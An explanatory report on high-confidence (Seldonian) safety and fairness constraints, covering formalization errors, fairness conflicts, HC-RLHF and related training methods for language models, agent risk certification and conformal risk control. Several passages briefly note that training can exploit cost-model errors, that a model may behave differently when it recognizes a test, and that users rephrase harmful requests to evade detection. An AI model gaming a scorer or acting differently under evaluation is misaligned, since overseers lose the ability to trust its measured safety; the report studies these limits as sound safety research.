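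Language models can write rules that are grammatically correct but have the wrong meaning. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, more than 96% of models' translations into a language for planning problems were well formed. On the Planetarium benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) used a grammar checker and relevant examples to help a small open model write LTL. With the best version, the model's output was well formed 92.8% of the time and correct 67.1% of the time, compared with 31.4% correct without help.

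Larger recent models do much better, but they still make systematic errors. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, sometimes treated "unless" as a simple "not" when translating aerospace requirements. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that newer models were almost perfect on most requirements but often reversed the if-then relationship in one requirement.

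Reversing a condition in a Seldonian constraint would be dangerous. Suppose a hospital wants the model to clear at most 10% of the patients who have a tumor, but the software reverses this and requires that at most 10% of the patients the model clears have a tumor. Among 1,000 patients, 100 have tumors, and the model clears 40 of them along with 860 healthy people. That is 40% of the patients with tumors, four times the intended limit. But only 4.4% of the 900 people it cleared have tumors, so the model easily meets the reversed limit.

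Even a logically correct translation can refer to the wrong things. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) points out that systems earned near-perfect scores on existing benchmarks that did not test whether they could connect a rule's terms to a new setting. If a user writes "don't harm older patients", someone still has to decide what age counts as older and which column of the data records harm.

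*Toward Safe LLM Agents* explains that software cannot check whether a formal translation matches what the user meant, because the software would need a correct formal version for comparison. A user who already had that version would not need a translation.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose a partial solution. A language model formalizes a rule, translates the result back into English, and formalizes that translation. A logic program checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. They tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on Texas traffic and wildlife laws. The meaning of rules that failed the check had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as that of rules that passed, according to an automated measure. But if the first formal version is wrong and the translation describes it accurately, the second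 will contain the same mistake and the two will match. The user has to read the translation to catch the mistake.

A second language model is not a reliable judge either. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), an AI judge rated 97% of one system's translations of mathematical statements as correct, but human experts found that only 66% were. Specialized checks can work well on the errors they target. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), one check was written only to catch rules that covered more files or data than the original sentence named, and it found 95% of the deliberately inserted errors of that kind.

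A simple safeguard for a Seldonian constraint would be to show the user a few imaginary models and say which ones satisfy the limit. A doctor who couldn't read the mathematical expression would still object to a limit that allowed a model to miss tumors in 40 of 100 patients who have them.

### Averages that hide a group

A limit can match the user's intent exactly and still allow serious harm. Suppose a model wrongly clears 40% of patients in a group that makes up a tenth of the total, and 2% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%. If 1,000 held-out records match these rates, they contain 58 errors, 40 of them among the group's 100 patients. The Hoeffding bound on the overall rate is then 9.7%, so the model passes a 10% limit even under this cautious test.

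A separate limit for that group would stop the model, but the hospital has to know that the group exists and record who belongs to it. It may also have to consider combinations of characteristics. Suppose a lender approves these shares of four equally large groups:

| | White | Black | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Women | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model approves men and women at the same rate, and Black and white applicants at the same rate, so it satisfies demographic parity for sex and for race. Yet it approves white men and Black women more than twice as often as everyone else.

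Covering every combination of characteristics soon requires too much data. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups. If the hospital divides a δ of 0.05 evenly among them and uses the exact binomial test, each group needs at least 95 cases without an error to meet a 10% limit. The total is about 97,000 held-out patients, even if the groups are all the same size. In practice, the user has to choose the groups that matter most.

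People may underestimate this problem. On average, participants in *EARN Fairness* tolerated a gap of 13% between subgroups, such as young women and older men, but only 9.3% between whole groups. One participant reasoned that larger gaps should be allowed when more factors are combined.

### Fairness definitions that conflict

A user who is unsure which definition of fairness to choose might ask for all of them. Satisfying them all is usually impossible if the outcome is more common in one group than in another. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and the lender approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

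| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Would not repay | 500 | 800 |
| Approved and would repay | 400 | 160 |
| Approved and would not repay | 100 | 160 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 32% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are equal across the two groups, so the model satisfies equalized odds exactly. But its approval rates differ, and approved applicants are more likely to repay in group A (four in five) than in group B (half).

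To make approvals equally reliable while still approving 80% of the people in group B who would repay, the lender could approve only 40 of the 800 who would not. The false positive rate would then be 5% in group B and 20% in group A. In general,

F = T × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v,

where p is the share of the group that would repay, T is the share of those people the lender approves, F is the share of the others it approves, and v is the share of approved applicants who repay. If T and v are the same in both groups but p is not, F has to differ. The exceptions are a lender that never approves anyone who would default and one that approves nobody who would repay.

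Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. When the error rates are equal, the gap in approval rates is (T − F) times the difference in p, which here is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The gap disappears only if T equals F, meaning the lender approves people who would repay and people who wouldn't at the same rate.

These conflicts arise when the limit requires exact equality, and allowing a tolerance can resolve them. The lender's gap of 0.18 is within the toolkit's preset limit of 0.2 for demographic parity, but its ratio of approval rates, 0.64, fails the preset limit for disparate impact. A tolerance of 0.05, closer to what the credit study's participants wanted, would require T and F to differ by at most 0.17 if the error rates stay equal. The lender could then do only slightly better than chance, approving 58% of the people who would repay and 42% of those who would not.

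A short calculation like this one, using the groups' repayment rates, could reveal a conflict before training. Without it, the user would see only No Solution Found.

### Labels that stand in for something else

A constraint can also refer to a label that isn't quite what the user cares about. In the Copenhagen study, an "error" was a disagreement with experts about an X-ray. Lenskjold and colleagues note that researchers still debate whether the X-ray criteria represent the patient's condition, and that experts sometimes disagree with each other. A limit on disagreement with experts is useful, but it doesn't directly limit how often patients get the wrong treatment.

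Fairness limits are especially unreliable when the label measures one group more completely than another. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 1,000 residents, 200 of whom commit an offense. Police patrol the first neighborhood more heavily and record 120 of its offenders, but only 60 in the second. A model that flags exactly the people in the police records makes no errors by those records, so it satisfies equal opportunity, predictive equality and equalized odds. But it misses 40% of the actual offenders in the first neighborhood and 70% in the second.

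Using the model can make the records more misleading. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes research on this effect in policing, where sending more police to an area produces more reported incidents, which then seem to justify sending even more. If someone retrains the model on the new records, the safety test will use them too.

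No statistical test can detect this from the police records alone. The user needs either another source of information, such as a survey of crime victims, or a constraint based on something the records measure equally well in both places.

### Fair predictions that do harm later

Even a fair and accurate prediction can lead to a decision that hurts people. Suppose repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. To satisfy demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups, a lender starts approving people from one group who have a 50% chance of repaying. The lender meets the requirement, but these borrowers' scores fall by 25 points on average. Researchers call such later effects delayed impact.

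Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, introduced a Seldonian algorithm called ELF that limits these effects directly. It came before Theia, the same group's algorithm for constraining later outcomes. ELF needs records of an existing model's predictions and of what later happened to each person, such as their savings rate two years after applying for a loan. The constraint is

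g(θ) = τ − E[I | group],

where I is the later outcome under the new model, with higher values being better, and τ is the lowest acceptable average. Setting τ to the average under the existing model requires the new one to do at least as well for that group.

Like Theia, ELF estimates the new model's effects by importance sampling and then runs the usual safety test.

The researchers tested ELF on the same foster-care task as Theia, with similar results. Every model it returned met the requirements for both racial groups, while models trained for the standard fairness definitions, including quasi-Seldonian models, always violated at least one requirement.

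ELF's models were 83% accurate with 1,000 records, compared with more than 90% for the other methods, but the difference shrank as the data grew. ELF returned a model in 91% of runs with 4,096 records.

The researchers simulated each person's later outcome as

I = α × prediction + (1 − α) × random noise,

where the prediction is 1 if favorable and 0 if not, and α was 0.9 in the main test. The noise does not depend on the model, so a group's average outcome improves only if the model gives that group more favorable predictions. In effect, the constraint told the new model not to reduce either group's rate of favorable predictions. The experiment therefore shows that ELF can enforce a limit on outcomes it must estimate, but it provides little evidence about effects as complicated as those of a real loan.

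The researchers also varied α. When predictions had less influence on later outcomes, ELF needed more data to return a model, and accuracy fell from 90% to as low as 84%. The models it returned still met both requirements.

Long-term outcomes also take years to collect. A bank that wants to know how loans affect people after ten years can only use loans made at least ten years ago, and Weber and colleagues caution that the effects may have changed since then. The user must choose which outcome to measure and when. A loan might reduce someone's savings after two years but pay for training that raises their income after ten.

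### Can a guarantee give false assurance?

A mathematical guarantee may make a poorly chosen limit look better than it is. A bank could advertise a model as "provably fair" because it satisfies demographic parity between men and women, even if it treats older applicants badly. The quasi-Seldonian classifiers in the foster-care experiment could have carried the same label. Weber et al. note that an adversary could even use ELF to enforce bias.

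Public scrutiny may not correct a bad limit. In Saha and colleagues' surveys, people who understood a fairness rule least were the least likely to object to it. The correlation was weak in the larger survey (about 0.11), but it suggests that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that people agree with a limit. There seems to be no study of whether a statistical guarantee makes people less critical.

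The best reply is that an explicit limit gives people something specific to criticize. The loan example in the toolkit paper uses this expression:

`abs((PR | [Male]) - (PR | [Female])) - 0.15 <= 0`

PR is the positive rate, here the share of applicants who get a loan. A reader can see that the limit allows a 15-point gap, covers only men and women, and does not depend on who would repay. An ordinary model also reflects choices about whom to favor, but they are much harder to find in its parameters or in a penalty weight. An outside auditor with access to the model and suitable data could apply the same test to groups that the bank left out.

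This reply is convincing only if the bank publishes the limit in words that applicants can understand. A certificate labeled "fair" omits the limit, which critics need to know. "We are 95% confident that approval rates for men and women differ by at most 15 percentage points" is less impressive, but it gives people a specific claim to dispute.

### Who should choose the limit?

Hoag and colleagues expect domain experts, such as doctors and hiring managers, to define what is unsafe or unfair. They know which outcomes are realistic and which errors matter, but they may not represent the people who bear the consequences. A bank's managers, for example, may prefer a loose fairness limit because a strict one could reduce profits.

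The credit study's longer list of characteristics suggests that asking the people affected would reveal harms that experts overlook. But the answers depend on whom the researchers ask. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), a survey of 197 people, those from non-majority demographic groups, especially people who were not men, found AI uses less acceptable. The eye patients with more education tolerated more risk. Of the 30 people recruited for the credit study, 29 had a university degree, so their tolerances may not represent the wider public's.

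*EARN Fairness* offers one way to handle disagreement. Each participant first explored the definitions with an interactive tool and chose privately. The researchers then grouped people with different preferences into teams and asked each team to decide unanimously. This takes much longer than a survey, but it makes participants explain their choices to people who disagree.

Some organizations do not appear to consult outsiders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one AI developer 0% for how it set its tolerance for risk. The assessors found no evidence that the developer had asked the public or regulators what risk is acceptable.

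A sensible arrangement would let affected people and domain experts decide together which harms to limit and how much of each to accept, within legal requirements. Statisticians would write the expression, check it against examples, and explain how much data each tolerance needs. The group should also allow time to reconsider before the safety test, since ten of the 26 people in the credit study changed their priorities as they learned more.

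## Can the method be used to train large neural networks and language models?

Researchers have used the Seldonian approach to train language models with up to three billion parameters. No one appears to have published a Seldonian training run for any of the most capable current models or for an agent that carries out long tasks.

The safety test does not limit the size of the model, because it uses only the model's outputs. The number of held-out records it needs depends on the limit, on δ, and on how much the measurements vary, but not on the number of parameters. A test on 4,000 prompts takes 4,000 responses from any language model. Each response takes more compute with a larger model, but the total is still small compared with the compute used for training.

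Finding a candidate that will pass the test takes much more computation. The algorithm has to train the network while keeping its predicted bound within the limit, and each additional constraint adds computation. If the candidate then fails the test, the algorithm returns No Solution Found after a full training run.

### Training only the final layer

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Gender bias in facial recognition* applies a constraint to an entire neural network. The network classifies 23,700 small photographs of faces as male or female. Its accuracy for one sex must be at least 0.8 times its accuracy for the other, with δ = 0.05. If it classifies 90% of men correctly, for example, it must classify at least 72% of women correctly. The developers chose this limit as an illustration and don't recommend it for real use.

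They ran 40 trials at each of 15 sample sizes. An ordinary network often broke even this loose limit, and more data did not make it fairer. The quasi-Seldonian network never broke the limit. It returned no model in any trial with about 64 images or fewer, and it needed about 10,000 images to return one every time. Its accuracy was within about 4% of the ordinary network's, without much tuning. Forty trials without a violation are consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 7%. The developers also measured fairness on the full set of images, including those used for training, so the results are weaker evidence of fairness on new faces.

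Training all 147,682 of this network's parameters under the constraint is slow. Seldonian Toolkit's *Efficiently training deep Seldonian networks* offers a shortcut, based on the conjecture that a network's early layers, which detect features such as edges and shapes, can usually learn without the constraint:

1. Split the images in half.
2. Train the whole network on the first half, ignoring the constraint.
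3. Remove the final layer and run every image through the remaining layers, which turn it into 256 numbers.
4. Train a new final layer on the numbers from the first half, this time with the constraint.
5. Run the safety test on the second half.

The new layer has only 514 parameters. Training it took less than ten seconds on an ordinary processor, and the resulting model passed the test. The developers first reported that the shortcut matched the fully constrained network, but they have since marked that comparison as inappropriate because the early layers had already learned from many images not counted in the graphs. The example shows that the shortcut can produce a model that passes, but not how much data the shortcut needs.

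The guarantee still holds because no layer was trained on the second half of the images. Someone who starts with a pretrained network must therefore find test data that the network has never seen, which is hard for a language model trained on much of the public internet. The shortcut can also fail if the early layers have discarded information that a fair model would need, since the final layer can only use what they pass on. The developers acknowledge that some networks may need to be split at an earlier layer.

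### How HC-RLHF works

For language models, researchers have put the constraint into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train models to respond as people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to score responses so that

Pr(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If response A scores two points higher than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses with higher scores, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

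When a single score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, training for one can damage the other, so a model may decline reasonable requests or help with dangerous ones. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model on people's judgments of which response is more helpful, and a separate cost model on their judgments of which is more harmful. It then trains the language model to maximize the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit, using the self-adjusting penalty weight of the Lagrangian approach. The method makes no allowance for sampling error.

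*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds that allowance. Its method, HC-RLHF, uses the measure

g(θ) = E[C(x, y)] − τ,

where C is the cost model's score for response y to prompt x, and τ is the highest acceptable average. During training, the algorithm looks for

max over θ, min over λ ≥ 0, of R(θ) − λ(C̄ + K·S − τ).

R is the average reward, including the penalty for drifting, and λ is the self-adjusting weight. C̄ is the average cost of the sampled responses, and S is the standard deviation of those costs. K is the inflated multiplier described earlier, which makes the constraint deliberately pessimistic.

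This pessimism can be large. With a batch of 128 responses, 4,000 held-out prompts and δ at 0.1, K is about 0.5, so the average cost in training must be about half a standard deviation below τ. The safety test itself requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations.

The constraint also changes how training treats individual responses. Suppose the average cost is −8, the standard deviation is 4 and K is 0.5. A response with a cost of 0 is penalized 8λ more than an average response for its higher cost, and another 4λ for adding to the spread. Unusually safe responses also add to the spread, so the combined penalty is smallest at a cost of −16 and rises again below that.

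After training, the algorithm generates a response to each held-out prompt, scores the responses with the cost model and applies the usual t-test.

### What the HC-RLHF experiments found

The researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, which have between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models for both. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, judged pairs of responses:

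| Language model | Judged on | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Overall, on sensitive topics | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Overall, on sensitive topics | 35% | 45% | 20% |

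The helpfulness and harmlessness ratings used 100 prompts, and the percentages for sensitive topics correspond to 83 prompts. The advantage in helpfulness is unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage in harmlessness is less certain. If the two methods were equally harmless, differences at least this large would arise about 6% of the time for Llama and 10% for Qwen.

The clearer gain was in helpfulness, which is odd because a stricter safety constraint would not normally make responses more helpful. Other differences in training may explain part of the gain, such as HC-RLHF's use of a simpler reinforcement learning procedure than the original Safe RLHF.

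The reward model used in training gave a much more favorable result for Qwen2.5-3B. When both methods' responses were safe, it scored HC-RLHF's higher 92% of the time. That is weaker evidence than the outside judge's ratings, because training had optimized the responses for this reward model.

To test the guarantee, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model, with 1,000 training examples per run, τ set to 0 and δ set to 0.1. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none broke the limit on a large held-out data set. Thirty trials without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. These results show that the pessimistic training worked, but because the safety test rejected no candidates, they don't show whether the test can catch a bad model.

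The limit was probably also easy to meet. In a separate comparison on Llama, the researchers trained one model with each method at five values of τ:

| τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Broken | Broken |
| HC-RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

Safe RLHF comfortably met the limit of zero, even though it has no safety test. The results at −9 and −12 suggest that HC-RLHF's extra margin helps when the limit is strict. The researchers acknowledge that one trial per limit cannot establish a failure rate.

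### What the HC-RLHF guarantee covers

The guarantee limits the average score from a learned cost model. How well it limits actual harm depends on that model, including what a score of zero means.

HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, which determine the difference between two scores but not their level. Adding 5 to every score would leave every predicted preference unchanged, but it could turn a model that meets the limit into one that breaks it. Safe RLHF avoids this problem with an extra term in the cost model's training, which *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes as

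−log σ(s·C(x, y)),

where s is 1 for a response that people labeled unsafe and −1 for one they labeled safe. This term pushes unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. HC-RLHF drops it.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows why this matters. Their starting model already had an average cost of about zero, although the cost model classified only 55% of its responses as safe. With that cost model, setting τ to 0 would only have required the trained model to be about as safe as the starting one, so they set τ to −10 instead.

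The cost model can also be wrong. If it gives low scores to confident but mistaken medical advice, a language model can meet the limit while giving such advice often. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it trains the language model to produce responses with low scores, including those that score low only because the cost model is wrong.

Measuring the scoring model's errors is a partial remedy. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives a high-confidence bound on the error of a language model that judges another model's responses. Suppose one test shows that the judge flags at most 1% of responses, and another shows that at most 2% of all responses are harmful ones that it misses. Then at most 3% are harmful. If each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, both hold with probability at least 90%. But the bound applies to responses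 from a particular model. If the developer retrains that model so that the judge flags fewer responses, the responses change and people have to label new ones.

*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) addresses the related problem of providing guarantees about a policy's performance without direct access to the true reward. Its algorithm, POSTPI, does this using human preferences and a safety test.

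The t-test's normal approximation is usually reasonable with 4,000 responses, but it can fail if a few very rare responses have extreme costs. Hoeffding's inequality would be practical with this many responses. If scores lie between −20 and 20, its margin is about 0.7 points at δ = 0.1, compared with 0.1 for a t-test when the standard deviation is 5. However, the inequality requires bounded scores, and the cost model's scores have no natural limits. The developer could cap them at 20, but the test would then treat every response scoring above 20 as equally bad.

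The HC-RLHF guarantee, like other Seldonian guarantees, covers only the mix of prompts used in the test. The researchers note that harmful requests could become more common and that people may rephrase them to evade detection. This is a serious restriction for a public chatbot, because some users look for prompts the developer did not test.

The algorithm as printed also contains a mistake. The constraint is on the average cost minus τ, but the safety test compares a bound on the average cost alone with zero, which is correct only when τ is 0. If τ is −9, a model with an upper bound of −3 passes the test even though its average cost could be six points above the limit. Subtracting τ from each score fixes this. The mistake does not affect the 30 trials, which used a τ of 0.

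### Averages that hide rare, severe responses

Even with a perfect cost model, a low average cost can hide serious harm. Suppose 990 of 1,000 responses have a cost of −10 and the other ten explain how to make a weapon and have a cost of 15. The average is −9.75. With 4,000 held-out prompts and the same proportions, the t-test's upper bound would be about −9.7, so the language model would meet a limit of −9.

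Learned scores make this more likely because they reflect how consistently people prefer one response to another, not how much worse the other one is. Nearly everyone might judge both an insult and the weapon instructions more harmful than a polite answer, so the two could get similar scores even though the instructions could lead to deaths.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "safety compensation". Its method penalizes unsafe behavior on each prompt separately, so very safe responses to some prompts can't make up for unsafe responses to others.

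Another approach is to train on the worst responses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that use conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst x% of outcomes, for a chosen x. In the weapons example, the average cost of the worst 1% of responses is 15, which makes the problem visible.

Chittepu and colleagues go further and constrain the whole distribution of costs. Their method, RAD, ranks the starting model's responses and the new model's responses by cost, then compares the two lists at each position, such as the median or the worst 1%. Ideally, the new model's cost is no higher at any position. But the training constraint only requires the improvements to average at least ten points across all positions, and it counts positions where the new model is worse as zero. A model that improved by 12 points at 99% of positions and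 got 100 points worse at the other 1% would satisfy the basic version. The researchers say such reversals typically shrink toward zero as training proceeds. Other versions of RAD give more weight to the costliest responses.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven versions of RAD, using three random seeds for each. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 94% to 97% for five versions of RAD and 88% and 92% for the other two. The best version focused on the responses that the cost model rated least safe. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o mini judged that version less harmful than Safe RLHF 29% of the time and more harmful 25% of the time, with ties on the rest. These gains are modest, and RAD, unlike HC-RLHF, sets no limit δ on the probability that its constraint fails.

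A Seldonian test could limit rare harms more directly by counting harmful responses instead of averaging scores. By the earlier calculation for rare harms, HC-RLHF's 4,000 held-out prompts could support a limit of about 0.06% at δ = 0.1, but only if none of the responses were harmful. HC-RLHF's own models were far from meeting that condition, since the cost model rated roughly 1% to 3% of their responses as harmful.

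A model with a low rate of harm across all prompts can still often respond harmfully to one of them. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, study the probability of a harmful response to a fixed prompt. Because ordinary sampling may find no examples when harm is rare, they search the tree of possible responses for harmful ones and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, as long as the classifier that identifies harmful text is correct. The method can therefore prove that a model breaks a limit, but a low total doesn't prove that the model meets it, because the search may have missed harmful responses.

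### Limiting how many examples get worse

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) applies a similar idea to fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a particular task. Fine-tuning can undo earlier safety training, especially if the new data contain harmful examples. Its method limits the share of safety examples on which the model gets noticeably worse.

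They start with 5,000 prompts paired with safe responses. For each pair, they measure

Δ = log(probability of the safe response before fine-tuning) − log(probability after).

A Δ of 0.1 means that the safe response has become about 10% less likely. In the main experiments, Δ may exceed 0.1 for at most 5% of the pairs.

Training needs a constraint that changes gradually, so the researchers replace the count with max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0), which simplifies to max(10Δ, 0) and is at least 1 whenever Δ exceeds 0.1. Its average must be at most 0.05, so the average decline must be at most 0.005, with improvements counted as zero. The training constraint is still an average, but improvements on some prompts can't cancel out declines on others.

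At each training step, the algorithm first computes the ordinary update. If that update would break the constraint or move toward the limit too quickly, the algorithm makes the smallest correction that prevents this. The extra calculation roughly doubles the time per step.

The researchers tested the method on three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. They then gave each model 700 new harmful prompts and used a classifier to flag harmful responses. These are the results when the task was grade-school math:

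| | Qwen 3.5 4B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 54.6% | 78.6% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% | 68.1% | 89.4% |
| After constrained fine-tuning | 36.0% | 54.8% | 79.4% |
| Math accuracy before fine-tuning | 17.0% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 63.3% | 30.0% | 35.5% |
| After constrained fine-tuning | 26.7% | 32.5% | 26.8% |

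The constraint prevented almost all of the increase in harm. On the smallest model, it also prevented most of the improvement in math. Two other methods kept harm about as low on that model, but left its math accuracy at about 14%. The constraint reduced accuracy much less when the task was to classify the sentiment of a sentence, leaving it only one to two percentage points below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

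However, the constraint only preserves the safety of the model it starts from, and even the safest of these models gave harmful responses to about a third of the prompts. The preliminary safety training had increased the rate of harmful responses in the two larger models, from 43% to 55% in Qwen 3.5 9B and from 55% to 79% in Llama.

The guarantee also differs from a Seldonian one. It applies to the 5,000 training examples, and even there it assumes exact calculations, whereas the algorithm estimates the constraint from small batches. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that this can lead to violations and suggest adding a buffer. The method has no held-out test and no δ. A test that counts how many new examples exceed the limit would be simple to add, but it would still measure the probability of prewritten responses. The researchers suggest scoring the model's own responses in future work.

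### Frontier models and long tasks

None of these experiments used a model nearly as capable as the best current ones. A larger model may learn to meet a constraint more easily, because it interprets requests more accurately, but it can also cause harms that a small model can't. A cost model trained to spot insults and criminal advice might miss a subtle flaw in a long computer program. The safety test also assumes that the model behaves the same way in testing and in use, which is less certain if the model can recognize a test.

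Current models also work as agents, using software tools to take many actions in a row. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) points out that an agent can't undo deleting a database or wiring a payment. It argues that the limit should apply to the probability that such an action happens at any point before the task ends.

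A low risk per action can still add up to a high risk per task. If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, about 18% of 200-action tasks will include at least one harmful action.

An agent's actions usually aren't independent, because earlier ones affect later ones. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) notes that this violates an assumption behind the usual statistical bounds. The solution is to count each task as one measurement, just as repeated visits by the same patient are counted as one.

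*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) examines how the risks of successive steps combine. Adding them gives a valid upper bound, but it can be too high if errors tend to occur in the same runs. The researchers audited complete runs to measure this overlap. The resulting bound was worse than simple addition when they audited few runs, but 13.7% tighter when they audited more. They leave tests on sequences of more than three steps to future work.

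Testing whole tasks is valid but takes a lot of work. To show that at most 0.1% of tasks end in serious harm, a developer would need about 3,000 test tasks with no serious harm. If each took eight hours, the agent would have to run for about 24,000 hours, and someone would have to check the results. The developer would also have to run dangerous tasks in a simulated environment, which might not match real use. If the developer then updated the model, the old results would no longer apply.

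Much of the 2026 work on guarantees for language models avoids retraining. *C-SafeGen* (2026) bounds the risk of a model that uses a guardrail when generating text, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward and cost without changing the model's weights.

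## Can a limit be enforced on a model that is already trained?

A limit can be enforced on a trained model if the model has a setting that the user can adjust without retraining. The setting might be the score below which a hospital clears a patient, the instructions a company gives a chatbot, or how far a new policy may depart from an old one. The user collects fresh data, called calibration data, and uses them to find a setting that meets the limit.

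Most of these methods grew out of conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that attaches guarantees to the outputs of any model. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, when applied to language models, these methods usually filter outputs or adjust a threshold without changing the model's parameters. This suits users who can't train the model, including those who access it only through a provider's service.

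### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a setting as a series of hypothesis tests. The user lists some settings and chooses a loss, which is a number for how bad each outcome is, along with a tolerance τ and a failure probability δ. For each setting s, the method starts from the pessimistic hypothesis

R(s) > τ,

where R(s) is the average loss in the population. It then computes a p-value, which limits how likely such good results would be if the hypothesis were true. A small p-value is evidence that the setting is acceptable.

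Suppose a hospital buys a model that gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100. The hospital will clear everyone below some cutoff, and it wants to wrongly clear at most 10% of patients. It tries five cutoffs on 200 fresh records, with δ set to 0.05 and p-values from an exact binomial calculation:

| Cutoff | Wrongly cleared | p-value | Dividing δ by five | Testing in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
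| 5 | 7 | 0.0005 | Pass | Pass |
| 10 | 10 | 0.008 | Pass | Pass |
| 15 | 12 | 0.032 | Fail | Pass |
| 20 | 16 | 0.21 | Fail | Fail, stop |
| 25 | 21 | 0.65 | Fail | Not tested |

The fourth column uses the Bonferroni correction, which gives each cutoff a fifth of δ, or 0.01. Seldonian algorithms do the same when they test a short list of candidates. The last column uses fixed sequence testing, in which the hospital chooses the order of the cutoffs before it sees the data, tests each one at the full 0.05, and stops at the first failure. This needs no correction, because a mistake can happen only if the first unacceptable cutoff in the order passes, and the probability of that is at most 5%.

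With either method, the guarantee covers all the passing cutoffs at once, so the hospital can pick the one that clears the most patients, 15 in this case, without collecting more data. The guarantee would still hold with a poorly chosen order, but the testing might stop early.

Learn then Test can also return an empty list, its equivalent of No Solution Found. This would happen if the lowest cutoff had wrongly cleared 14 patients instead of seven. That cutoff's p-value would be 0.093, and the higher cutoffs would do no better, because they clear everyone the lowest one does.

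Angelopoulos and colleagues designed the method for settings with only a few numbers. Six numbers with ten possible values each give a million combinations to test, so the method can't replace neural network training.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a rule that has no δ. It picks the least cautious setting for which

(L₁(s) + … + Lₙ(s) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ τ,

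where Lᵢ(s) is the loss on calibration record i and B is the largest possible loss. The extra B stands for the next patient and assumes the worst about that patient. In the hospital example, a cutoff of 20 gives (16 + 1)/201, or 8.5%, and a cutoff of 25 gives 10.9%. The rule therefore picks 20, which Learn then Test rejected.

The proof relies on exchangeability, meaning that the next patient is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 people. If the hospital knew all n + 1 losses and chose a cutoff at which they averaged at most 10%, the next patient's expected loss would also be at most 10%. The hospital doesn't know the next patient's loss, so the rule assumes the worst possible value. The resulting cutoff is at least as cautious, so the expected loss is no higher.

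That last step fails for losses that sometimes rise as the setting becomes more cautious. Suppose a chatbot makes four medical claims and drops those below a confidence threshold. If only the claim with the highest confidence is false, keeping all four gives an error rate of 25%, but the strictest threshold keeps only the false claim, which raises the rate to 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the rule can fail almost completely for losses like this.

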